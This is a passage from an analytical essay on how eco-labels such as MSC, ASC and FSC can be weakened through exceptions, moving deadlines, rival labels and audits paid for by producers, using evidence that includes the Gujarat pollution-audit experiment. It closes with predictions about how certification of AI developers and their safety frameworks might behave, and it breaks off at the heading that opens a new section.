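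The Norwegian data could support a matched difference-in-differences study, which the Vietnamese and Chilean data could not. Researchers could follow farms from years before certification, which would help them spot improvements made in preparation for it. They could check whether lice counts fall just before an audit and rise again afterwards, and whether neighbouring farms begin to treat less. They would also need to adjust for ownership, because companies with a large local share treat more often anyway. If those companies are also more likely to seek certification, a simple comparison would make the difference look like an effect of the label.

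Public data can also connect farms to the wild fish that the lice rules are meant to protect. Larsen, Vormedal and Vollset (2024), in *Negative association of sea lice from fish farms on recreational fishing catches*, compared farm lice data with anglers' catches of wild salmon in different production areas. More lice were associated with smaller catches, but this does not prove that the lice were the cause.

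The effect of ASC certification in Norway may be easiest to detect during the few weeks each spring when young wild salmon migrate to sea. The legal limit in those weeks is 0.2 mature female lice per fish, while Science Norway's *Norway has the strictest aquaculture regulations in the world* gives ASC's limit as 0.1. If the label works, certified farms should have fewer lice than other farms mainly in those weeks, although ASC's exceptions to its own limit would make the difference harder to detect. Finding no difference would still be weak evidence about Chile, where ASC's requirements are much stricter than the law.

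## How to tell whether a standard is being weakened

ASC's exceptions to its own lice limit are one example of how a label's requirements can weaken while its logo stays the same. Shoppers have no way to notice the change. An impact study that pools certificates from many years may also miss it, and attribute the effects of one set of rules to another.

| Route | What happens | Sign to look for |
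|---|---|---|
| Text | The standard owner drops a requirement or replaces a limit with a plan | The requirement scores lower in the new version |
| Interpretation | Certifiers accept weaker evidence for an unchanged rule | The same evidence earns a higher score than before |
| Exceptions and deadlines | Producers keep their certificates while a requirement does not yet bind them | More certificates carry a waiver or an overdue improvement |
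| Rival label | Producers move to a label with easier rules | Labeled output shifts towards the label that demands less |

Showing that a standard is being weakened takes at least two measurements of the same thing, made at different times. Critics of eco-labels have mostly documented that standards were weak at one point in time, which doesn't show that they were getting weaker.

### FSC's written rules and those of its American rival

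In 1994, a year after FSC's founding, the American Forest & Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave timber companies more flexibility than FSC did. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) describes how campaigners attacked SFI as a sham, including in a full-page New York Times advertisement in 2005.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) tested whether two labels competing for the same forests undercut each other, by comparing FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016. The paper separates three things that other researchers had often treated as one: which issues a label covers, how prescriptive its rule on each issue is, and where it sets any limit, such as the largest area a company may clear-cut. It ranks mandatory limits as the most prescriptive kind of rule, followed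 by mandatory plans or procedures, and then rules that leave the matter to the company's discretion.

Most of the changes came in 2010, when at least one of the labels revised its rules on 27 of the 48 issues. On 18 of these, mostly ecological issues, the label with the more prescriptive rule (usually FSC) tightened it while the other did less or nothing. But FSC removed requirements on land tenure and on benefits to local communities, which brought it closer to SFI. SFI mainly added requirements that help the whole industry, such as training workers and educating the public. In 2015 it also tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, which probably do cost companies money.

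This is fairly good evidence against a race to the bottom in the text of these two standards. It covers only one country and only the written rules, so certifiers could have been applying the stricter rules more leniently at the same time. SFI's additions also show why counting requirements can mislead, since a label could look much stricter after adding ten rules that companies would follow anyway.

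Criticism may be one reason standards tighten. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline (2019), in *Controversy over Voluntary Environmental Standards*, argue that disputes over labels usually do more good than harm. For example, Nordic countries backed eco-labelling guidelines from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as a replacement for private labels. After the organization published them in 2005, MSC quickly adopted them and won over some of its opponents. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline rely mainly on this one label, and they did not measure how strict its rules became.

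### Deadlines that move

According to MSC's *Fisheries improving*, a fishery must meet its conditions within its five-year certificate or face suspension. But SeaChoice's *A Decade of MSC Certification in Canada* (2017) reports that eight of ten Canadian fisheries that had renewed their certificates started the new one with conditions that continued or closely resembled old ones. Certifiers gave these eight another two to four years, so they could take seven to nine years to reach the best-practice score, using the logo throughout.

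In four of the eight cases, the certifiers recorded the conditions as extended or rewritten. In the other four, they treated the conditions as new because MSC's standard had changed, but SeaChoice judged them to be the old conditions. No Canadian fishery had yet lost its certificate for missing a deadline on ecosystem damage, though two had lost theirs or had them suspended because of the state of the target stock.

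SeaChoice also looked at 40 ecosystem conditions that fisheries had completed, 34 of them through research or new analysis and only six through changes such as lower quotas or closed areas. MSC's rules allow fisheries to complete conditions through research because auditors often set such a condition when they don't know how much damage a fishery does. Allowing this may be a weakness in the standard, but it isn't evidence that the standard has become weaker.

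MSC listed 11 ways in which a fishery could reach reassessment with unmet conditions, in a consultation reproduced in Make Stewardship Count's *MSC March 2019 Conditions consultation survey* (2019). Several arise only because reassessment begins before the fifth year is over. But a condition could also carry over into the next certificate if the certifier had set it partway through the old one, or in "exceptional circumstances". Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of campaign groups, objected that certifiers were invoking exceptional circumstances at the end of a certificate, although the guidance was meant for setting deadlines at the start. If that is right, certifiers were interpreting the guidance more loosely even though its text had not changed.

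Outsiders can rarely see a standard being weakened. When certifiers asked the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) what a rule meant, it answered in interpretation documents that it did not publish, according to SeaChoice, and other people learned of these only when an audit report cited one.

The Canadian count covers only one point in time, so it shows that deadlines were softer than MSC described, but not whether they were getting softer. Anyone could now check the trend, because MSC publishes a log of the conditions set for every fishery assessed and certified since April 2015.

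Some exceptions apply to many fisheries at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, MSC's *Derogation 6* moved the deadlines for eligible conditions back by 12 months, even if the new deadline fell after the certificate ended. That exception had an obvious cause and a fixed length.

The exception for Pacific tuna is harder to judge. Governments manage these stocks jointly, and their commission was slow to agree on harvest strategies, the plans for adjusting catches to the state of a stock. In December 2021, MSC (2021) warned that yellowfin and bigeye fisheries were increasingly likely to be suspended in June 2023. By the time MSC released its next standard, 33 tuna fisheries faced suspension, according to SeafoodSource's *MSC's newest standard sets sustainability bar higher for tuna fisheries*. The new rules offered them a way to stay certified. They would get more time, but would have to finish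 with a score of 100 for their harvest strategy instead of the usual 80, according to MSC's *Reviewing Principle 1 harvest strategies*. For stocks with an earlier certificate, MSC capped the extra time at five years. The exception will therefore count as dilution only if the fisheries keep their certificates without reaching 100.

That new standard, Version 3, came out in October 2022 with stronger requirements, including on sharks. Certified fisheries originally had until November 2028 to adopt it, but MSC's *Derogation 10 implementation Fisheries Standard v3* moved the date to November 2030 because MSC wanted time to fix and test parts of the text. Make Stewardship Count was "incredibly disappointed", according to SeaChoice's *New MSC standard delayed*. MSC at first excluded from the delay the tuna fisheries that had taken up their special arrangement early, but by June 2025 it had included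 them.

MSC now expects to publish Version 4 in September 2027. According to MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions*, a certified fishery must use Version 4 at its next reassessment if its current certificate expires after 1 March 2030. A fishery whose certificate expires in February 2030 could apparently renew under the older Version 2.01 and keep that certificate until 2035, more than 12 years after MSC published stricter rules. The delay does not affect every fishery, because some have already moved to Version 3.

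Similarly, in July 2026 ASC gave farms an extra year, until May 2028, to move from separate rules for each species to a single Farm Standard (ASC 2026). It also issued an interim version that pauses audits against "a small number" of requirements until February 2027. ASC says some of the information is already collected in other ways and some requirements need refining. The announcement does not name the paused requirements, so farms' customers cannot tell from it whether those requirements matter.

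### How an easier rival changes the total

Producers can also lower their standards by switching labels. Fischer and Lyon's model shows why adding an industry label to a campaigners' label may do more harm than good, even if both labels are honest.

Firms in the model differ in θ, the cost of one unit of environmental improvement. A label demands s units, and customers pay p(s) for goods that meet it. Each extra unit adds less to the price than the one before. A firm's profit is:

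```
profit = p(s) − θ × s
```

Each firm chooses the label that gives it the most profit, or no label. The campaigners set s to get the most total improvement, and the industry association sets it to get the most total profit. In Fischer and Lyon's worked case, p(s) = ln(1 + s) and firms' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. For every 100 firms, the results are:

| Labels available | Firms with campaigners' label | Units each | Firms with industry label | Units each | Total units |
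|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' only | 15.6 | 9 | – | – | 140 |
| Industry's only | – | – | 43.2 | 2.16 | 94 |
| Both | 8.4 | 9 | 42.3 | 1.53 | 140 |

When the industry introduces its own label alongside the campaigners' label, about 7 firms switch to the easier rules and each delivers roughly 7.5 fewer units of environmental improvement, a loss of about 54 units. Another 35 firms that had no label adopt the industry's and deliver about 1.5 units each, a gain of about 54. The number of labeled firms more than triples and profits rise, but the environment is no better off.

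The two effects cancel only because costs are evenly spread. In simulations with other cost distributions, the easier label did harm when most firms could improve fairly cheaply, because it mainly took members from the campaigners' stricter label, which could have reached most of those firms by itself. The easier label helped when only a few firms could improve cheaply, because the stricter label would never have attracted most firms. Whenever the campaigners responded by loosening their own rules, total improvement fell. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that a second label may be useful early in an industry's development and harmful later, once most firms have learned how to improve.

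They also assume that customers know what each label requires. Customers who cannot tell the labels apart might pay as much for the easier one, and the strict label would then presumably lose more members. In *But What Does it Mean?*, Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018) let customers spend effort learning what labels mean, and found no simple relationship between how much effort this takes and the total environmental impact. Campaigners' labels can also compete with one another. In the model in *Inefficient NGO labels*, the campaigners behind an established label may have it cover fewer issues than it otherwise would, to keep rivals out.

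The same reasoning is the best argument for easy entry rules. In the earlier joining model, 50 of the 100 producers faced compliance costs of 30 and stayed out because the label was worth only 10. A label that required only a first step costing 6 would attract all 50, if it brought the same benefit and charged the same fee of 2. The world might gain more from 50 small improvements by bad producers than from a stricter rule for good ones. This depends on whether the first step is a real change and whether stricter labels lose members to the easy one.

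There is little field evidence that easier labels help weaker producers improve, and Chile's industry-backed CERTFOR had no detectable effect on forest conversion. In 2018, MSC's accreditation body asked it whether fisheries should have to adopt measures such as harvest control rules before they are certified. A certifier can help weaker fisheries without lowering the label's standard by supporting them in a separate programme until they qualify, as MSC now does with some fisheries.

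### MSC's growth and the move to large boats

A standard owner may have reasons to make certification easy to get. In 2019, MSC earned £21 million of its £26 million income from fees and royalties paid by companies using its logo, according to *Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020). MSC also wanted a third of the world's catch to be certified or in assessment by 2030. The income and the target both give it a reason to set rules that the fleets landing the most fish can meet, though it would also lose income if retailers stopped trusting the logo.

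Ponte (2012), in *The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and the Making of a Market*, argued that the MSC had come to suit the commercial interests of fishing companies and retailers in rich countries. Poorer countries supplied about half of the world's fish exports, but a large majority of certified fish came from rich countries.

Le Manach and colleagues found that small boats' share of the certified catch fell from almost 70% in late 2000 to an average of 8% since 2009. They counted a boat as small if it was under 12 metres long and did not use towed gear such as bottom trawls. Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) later disclosed in *Correction* that four of the five authors had current or past ties to BLOOM, a group that campaigns against MSC's practices. The journal followed up and found no problem with the study's design or analysis.

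The shift to large boats is weak evidence of dilution. MSC had barely started certifying in 2000, so one or two fisheries could dominate the figures. A full assessment costs between $20,000 and $300,000, according to Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline, and as in fish farming, large producers can more easily afford it. Large boats would probably have come to dominate even if MSC had never changed a rule. Their size also doesn't show whether they fish sustainably. Better evidence would be that MSC relaxed a rule that had been keeping large fleets out.

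### Scoring each version

Anyone with a label's published rules and some record of how the standard owner applies them can measure directly whether the label has weakened. The method therefore also suits AI companies' safety frameworks, which the companies can revise.

1. Freeze a list of requirements, with weights, before reading the new version. Include important issues that the label does not yet cover, so that additions count, and leave out rules that nearly every producer would follow anyway.
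2. Score the text of each version. A scale based on Judge-Lord and colleagues' categories could give 0 for no rule, 1 for a rule that leaves the matter to the producer, 2 for a mandatory plan and 3 for a mandatory limit. Record the limit as well, because a lice limit that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per fish would still score 3.
3. Count the exceptions. For each requirement, find the share of certified producers that it does not currently bind because of a waiver, a paused audit or an overdue condition. Multiply the text score by the share it does bind.
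4. Test the interpretation by giving certifiers an old audit file and asking them to score it under current guidance. MSC is already testing its draft Version 4 by having assessors apply it to real fisheries on paper, so this is practical.
5. Track the share of applicants that fail.
6. Score any rival label on the same list, and track each label's share of labeled output.

Suppose a fish-farm label replaces Version 1 with Version 2, and the frozen list has four requirements of equal weight:

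| Requirement | V1 text | Farms exempt | V1 effective | V2 text | Farms exempt | V2 effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lice | 3 | 0% | 3.0 | 3 | 40% | 1.8 |
| Seabed condition | 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Source of feed | 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 2 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Escapes | 3 | 0% | 3.0 | 2 | 0% | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **9** | | **8.8** | **10** | | **7.3** |

The text score rose from 9 to 10, so the standard owner can truthfully announce stricter rules. But the effective score fell from 8.8 to 7.3, mostly because 40% of farms now have a waiver from the lice limit. If the seabed exemptions are temporary and end on schedule, the effective score will return to 8.8, so it helps to record when each exception is due to end and check whether it does.

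The total also doesn't show that the new version replaces a limit on escapes with a plan. Someone who cared most about escapes and gave them double weight would get a text score of 12 for both versions. Anyone who chose the weights after seeing the results could make the new version look better or worse, so the weights need to be fixed in advance.

Failure rates need similar care, because a single figure cannot show a trend. According to Le Manach and colleagues, at the end of 2017 MSC had 210 certified fisheries, 76 that had been suspended or had withdrawn, and 44 (about 13% of the total) that had failed their first assessment.

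A falling failure rate may only mean that the applicants have improved. Suppose 30% of weak applicants and 10% of strong ones fail. If the share of weak applicants drops from half to a fifth, the overall failure rate drops from 20% to 14% under the same rules. A drop in failures among applicants with similar pre-assessment results would be much better evidence that the standard was being weakened, but MSC's pre-assessments are confidential.

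## How to tell whether auditors are independent of those they audit

Certifiers have a financial reason to interpret a standard generously. Audit capture occurs when an auditor favours the interests of the producer it audits, usually because that producer chooses and pays it.

### What a strict certifier stands to lose

Fisheries prefer certifiers that are likely to pass them, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). Passing a fishery also brings the certifier yearly audits and a later reassessment to carry out, whereas failing it usually ends the work.

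Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline put the price of a yearly audit at 15% to 20% of what the first assessment costs. If that assessment costs $100,000, four yearly audits and a reassessment would bring the certifier about another $170,000. The certifier loses this revenue if it fails the fishery, and it may also lose other clients who hear about the decision.

Lenient certifiers can grow over time even if nobody deliberately bends a score. Many scores are judgement calls, and a certifier whose honest judgement happens to be lenient will attract more clients than a strict one.

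Accreditation and reputation are supposed to counteract this. A certifier that cares only about money gains from passing a fishery that should fail if:

```
V > q × L
```

A certifier profits from wrongly passing a client if the future work this brings is worth more than the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. If the work is worth $170,000 and a suspended certifier would lose $2 million of business with other clients, leniency pays unless the chance of being caught is at least 8.5%. Accreditation bodies can raise that chance by checking the certifier's work, and can raise the loss by threatening suspension.

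Reputation can raise L too, but probably not by much for an eco-label. Fish from every certified fishery carries the same MSC logo, so shoppers can't easily favour fish approved by a strict certifier. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline also suggest that MSC may have overlooked some non-compliance because its income depends on the logo. The accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), is a separate organisation, which should help.

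### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which were required by law and not part of a voluntary label. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an accredited auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

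The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

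For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
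- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

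Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

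The table covers all the pollutants, using approximate figures derived from the study's regressions.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. These firms were able to measure pollution accurately but often failed to do so under the old system.

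In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate is partly due to a few very dirty comparison plants, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

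The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points in this survey, a change that was not statistically significant. The plants that cut pollution were mostly the worst polluters. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply over 70% of the time, while those just above the limit faced such penalties less than 10% of the time. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

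The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the readings, and repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The effect could fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

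The same team's *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that worked under the old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the repeat measurements found, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. A few firms were accurate, and they seemed to earn more than the others, but the sample was too small to be sure. Plants that used accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. Reputation could therefore keep some honest auditors in business, but it did not stop dirty plants from hiring less accurate ones.

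### Honest audits of a voluntary label

A producer that dislikes honest audits can leave a voluntary label. In the earlier joining model, if the label is worth 10 and honest certifiers replace those that pass everyone, half of the 100 producers would leave and only 10 would improve. Honest audits make the label accurate, but how much producers improve still depends on what the label is worth. The standard owner may also be reluctant to introduce honest audits because it would lose members.

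Credit rating agencies can have the same conflict of interest as pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

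After the experiment, Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research. Indian national rules introduced in August 2025 also provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and jurisdiction could still undermine auditors' credibility. A standard owner could try random assignment without a new law by making it a condition of using its logo.

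### Objections to MSC certificates

No comparable experiment exists for eco-labels, so the evidence on certifiers' leniency is less direct. Much of it comes from formal objections, which let outsiders challenge a decision to certify a fishery.

Christian and colleagues found 19 objections to MSC certifications between 2001 and 2011. Only one, a Scottish government body's challenge to a Faroese mackerel fishery, prevented a fishery from being certified. At least three others ended early because one objector withdrew over the cost, another did not pay the fee, and a third reached an agreement with the fishery. Fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries in MSC's database but 35% of the certified catch.

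Several people who wrote the review worked for groups that had filed some of these objections, including Greenpeace and Oceana. Their count is easy to check, but they had an interest in concluding that certifiers were too generous.

A low success rate for objections could mean that certifiers are usually right, or that objections are too hard to win. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) reports that the fee for objecting was up to £15,000 until August 2010, when MSC cut the maximum to £5,000. Objectors had only 15 days after the final report to file. They had to show that the certifier had made a factual or procedural mistake, ignored important information, or made a decision that "no reasonable certification body could have reached". The adjudicator, typically a lawyer from MSC's roster, did not decide whether the score itself was correct.

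This test is poorly suited to detecting capture. Suppose competent assessors looking at the same evidence could score a fishery anywhere from 50 to 70 on an indicator, and the pass mark is 60. A certifier that always chooses a score near the top of the range will pass every such fishery without giving any unreasonable scores. Certifiers have a financial incentive to favour the client slightly in many close cases, but the test detects only extreme decisions.

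Defenders of the procedure reply that an objection can do some good even if the fishery is certified, because it may lead to changed scores or additional conditions. A count of blocked certificates misses these improvements, so it is poor evidence that objections are useless and doesn't show how often certifiers are wrong.

In February 2025, MSC began piloting a different procedure. An adjudicator still checks whether an objection is admissible, but ASI's technical experts then investigate it. Hearings take place only in exceptional cases. MSC expects most objections to take two to three months, compared with up to nine before, and to cost less. Objections must concern how the certifier applied the rules, including its reasons for the scores, and must rely on information the certifier received during the assessment or the life of the certificate.

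Investigation by technical experts is probably an improvement, and lower costs should help small groups. But ASI also supervises the certifiers, so a successful objection may expose a failure in its own oversight. To show that ASI can judge objections, MSC cites an analysis in which ASI agreed with adjudicators' decisions on 50 past objections more than 95% of the time. This is weak evidence if those objections succeeded about as rarely as the first 19, because someone who rejected every one would also have agreed with the adjudicators about 95% of the time. ASI's judgments on the few that succeeded would be more useful.

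### Capture, or a lack of skill, time or access

Auditors can also make mistakes because they lack the skill, time or access to do the job properly. If an auditor cannot recognise a depleted fish stock, random assignment would do little to help. Training would do little if the auditor recognises the depletion but wants to keep the client.

| Problem | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Errors favour the client and shrink when someone else chooses and pays the auditor | Independent assignment and payment, repeat audits |
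| Lack of skill | Errors go in both directions and persist whoever pays | Training, specialist auditors |
| Lack of time | Missing measurements, fees below the cost of the work | A minimum budget or number of audit days |
| Lack of access | Different auditors miss the same things | Rights to visit sites and see data, better monitoring |
| Weak rules | Auditors agree with one another, but outsiders find the result unacceptable | A stricter standard |

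Christian and colleagues describe three cases that show how these problems differ. In the New Zealand hoki fishery, objectors said that the certifier had accepted the fishery's own proposed level of accidental seabird catch, although a government panel had called that level unacceptably high. The certifier's decision is consistent with capture, but it could also have reflected an honest disagreement.

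The Pacific hake fishery is more a case of weak rules. The certifier did not consider a new stock assessment showing a higher risk of overfishing, and the adjudicator ruled that MSC's procedures allowed this because the assessment came out while certification was under way. In the Canadian longline swordfish fishery, observers covered only 5% of the fishing, so even a fully independent auditor would have struggled to find out how many sharks and turtles died.

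Repeat audits can help show whether an auditor is captured or unskilled. Suppose two certifiers each audit 100 farms, half of which deserve to pass, and an independent team finds that each got 20 wrong. The first wrongly passed 18 farms and wrongly failed 2, while the second made 10 mistakes of each kind. The second probably needs better training. The first may be captured, but it may also be short of time, since a failure usually takes more work to justify than a pass. The stronger test is to change who chooses and pays the auditor and see whether the same audit firm's results change, as they did in Gujarat.

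Problems can also occur together. Gujarat's auditors had both a reason to please their clients and fees too low to cover the work, and the new rules addressed both. Greenpeace has complained that MSC assessments vary widely in quality and consistency, which could come from differences in either skill or leniency. If several certifiers scored the same fishery's file and the one the fishery had hired consistently gave the highest scores, capture would be the more likely explanation.

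### A checklist for independence

1. **Who selects the auditor?** It should be someone other than the producer, preferably by random choice from a pool of qualified firms. If the producer can reject the auditor it gets, it may still be able to avoid strict ones.

2. **Who pays, and is it enough?** Producers can fund the audits, as long as the money goes through a central pool and the fee does not depend on the result. It should also cover the full cost of the work. The very low prices in Gujarat were a warning sign that anyone could have noticed without measuring any pollution.

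3. **Who rotates the auditors, and how often?** Rotation limits how close an auditor gets to one client, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. An auditor who must leave one plant still needs a reputation for leniency to win the next. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, because auditors need time to learn about the client.

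4. **Who rechecks the work?** The rechecker should choose cases at random, arrive unannounced and repeat the measurements. Someone who only reviews paperwork may miss invented data. It also matters whether the rechecker depends on the auditors for income, and whether auditors lose money or their accreditation when they are wrong.

5. **Who can appeal, and what must they prove?** Outsiders should be able to challenge a pass at a price that a small group can afford. The reviewer should ask whether the decision was correct, not just whether it was reasonable, and should not be judging its own earlier oversight.

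6. **What is published?** CDEI found that credible certification schemes explain how they carry out assessments and openly communicate the results, though they need not publish everything. To judge independence, outsiders need each auditor's pass rate, the results of its rechecks and any other business it does with the client. Pass rates alone can mislead, because some auditors may have better clients. Recheck results would let buyers see which auditors are accurate, and would give auditors more reason to protect their reputations.

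## What the eco-label record predicts for AI, and where the comparison fails

In *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, Matus and Veale (2021) recommended that AI certification draw on sustainability labels rather than networking standards, the technical rules that let devices from different makers connect. Most proposals at the time resembled networking standards and came mainly from bodies such as IEEE and ISO. Manufacturers follow networking standards without much policing because a phone that ignores them cannot join the network. But an AI system still works if its developer collects the training data carelessly, so Matus and Veale expected the networking approach to fail for qualities that buyers cannot see.

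The main similarity between eco-labels and AI certification is that both concern qualities hidden from outsiders. For AI, Matus and Veale give examples such as how a developer gathers its data and how much carbon training emits. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes qualities that outsiders can detect by observing a system many times, such as bias, from those they cannot detect without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested the system before release.

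In both fields, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Overfishing hurts future fishers, and if someone uses a model to help build a weapon, the victims may not be the developer's customers. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for preventing these harms than for a product that works well.

These similarities justify studying eco-labels, but not assuming that an AI version would succeed. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label "built on the success of the Fairtrade mechanism", but leaves a thorough assessment of such labels' impact outside its scope. Dietz and Grabs's *Additionality and Implementation Gaps in Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (2022) had already compared Fairtrade with four other coffee schemes, using 54 indicators and data on 659 Honduran producers. No scheme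 had grown substantially while keeping strong additionality. The commercially successful schemes showed little impact, and farmers found the stricter ones hard to enter.

### Five predictions

If AI labels work as eco-labels have, five predictions should hold. Because there are so few frontier developers, one exception would not refute a prediction, but a consistent pattern of exceptions would.

**1. The developers that join first already do most of what the label requires.** Certified fish stocks were doing better than others before MSC existed, and Chilean companies that chose FSC had already been clearing forest more slowly than their competitors. Melnychuk and colleagues say that a fishery must already perform well to be certified. But joining can also change behavior. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that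 joining ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, improved their compliance with the law.

Researchers can test this prediction on AI by finding out when developers adopted each promised practice. The prediction fails if the early signatories adopted most of the practices only after talks about the promises began, while similar developers that did not sign did not adopt them. Counting only the changes made after signing would miss any made in preparation, as it would have for the Bahamian lobster fishery.

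**2. Developers meet cheap or profitable requirements and miss costly ones.** Canadian fisheries mostly met their ecosystem conditions through research rather than by fishing differently. Evidensia's *How effective is private regulation in incentivizing more sustainable production practices* reports that falling premiums left certified coffee farmers with less money and motivation to continue costly practices. Publishing a policy costs an AI developer little, and good security recovers part of its cost by protecting trade secrets, but delaying a profitable model by six months is expensive.

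The prediction is wrong if developers keep hard promises about as often as easy ones. Whoever tests it should rank the promises by difficulty before checking compliance, because otherwise they may assume that any promise a developer kept was easy.

Visibility could produce a similar pattern. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, used pollution data from 1991 to 2005 for 159 countries, 73 of which had data on water. ISO 14001 certification reduced sulphur dioxide emissions in some countries but was not associated with less water pollution in any group of countries. They suggest that companies concentrate on air pollution because people notice it more. An AI developer might likewise publish a safety report because everyone can see whether it has, rather than because reports are cheap. Comparing how often developers keep expensive promises that outsiders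 can check with how often they keep cheap ones that outsiders can't check would help separate the two explanations.

**3. Schemes relax their rules when the rules begin to constrain members.** The evidence for this prediction is rather thin. MSC gave Pacific tuna fisheries more time when they faced suspension, but those fisheries must eventually reach a higher score than before. FSC's American standard mostly became stricter under competition. The coffee results fit the prediction, but comparing schemes cannot show whether the weak ones were ever stronger.

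A developer's safety framework may require an expensive safeguard only once a model has a certain dangerous capability. Until then, the rule costs little to follow, so the developer's record of compliance is almost no evidence of what it will do later. The prediction fails if developers apply the safeguards as written when their models reach these capabilities. It also fails if developers are no more likely to loosen rules that are about to apply than other rules. That comparison is imperfect, because a developer may learn that a rule is badly designed only when it has to apply it.

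**4. Auditors that developers choose and pay report more compliance than independent ones.** The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence for this, since the same audit firms reported more violations when someone else assigned and paid them. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of a single credit rating agency. Its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team responsible for the ratings business, so the agency evidently had people who could do the job properly. The gap in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

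In AI, auditors hired by developers and independent auditors could assess the same model against the same rules. The prediction fails if their results agree on average, or if the auditors hired by developers are stricter. Both need the same access, because a developer may show more to an auditor it trusts, who could then find more faults without being stricter. The independent auditors must also be independent in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the auditing industry, as well as the AI industry, could capture the body that supervises AI auditors.

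**5. Labels add most where law and public measurement already exist.** In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that the regulator was likely to punish. In fisheries, strong pressure from MSC occurred only alongside substantial government management, but this shows only where the label is used. Melnychuk and colleagues found no strong interaction between the effects of label and government measures, and they suggest that voluntary measures might matter more where governments do little.

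Two findings are also direct evidence against the prediction. Potoski and Prakash found a reduction in sulphur dioxide only in countries with less strict environmental rules. In Chile, the private schemes slowed forest clearing while the native forest law was stalled in parliament.

Law and measurement may therefore have different effects. A label adds little when the law already requires the same thing. Frank and Oremus (2025) compared American fish stocks with European ones and estimated that the rebuilding rules Congress passed in 1996 made unhealthy populations 52% larger than they would otherwise have been. A label that required the same rebuilding could be credited with much of this increase without having caused any of it. By contrast, public measurement and laws that punish false reports make a label harder to fake.

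The prediction is wrong as stated if AI labels change conduct at least as much in places with neither safety laws nor public data as in places with both. Testing the effects of law and data separately would be better, and it would not be surprising if only the part about data proved correct.

### Where the comparison is weak

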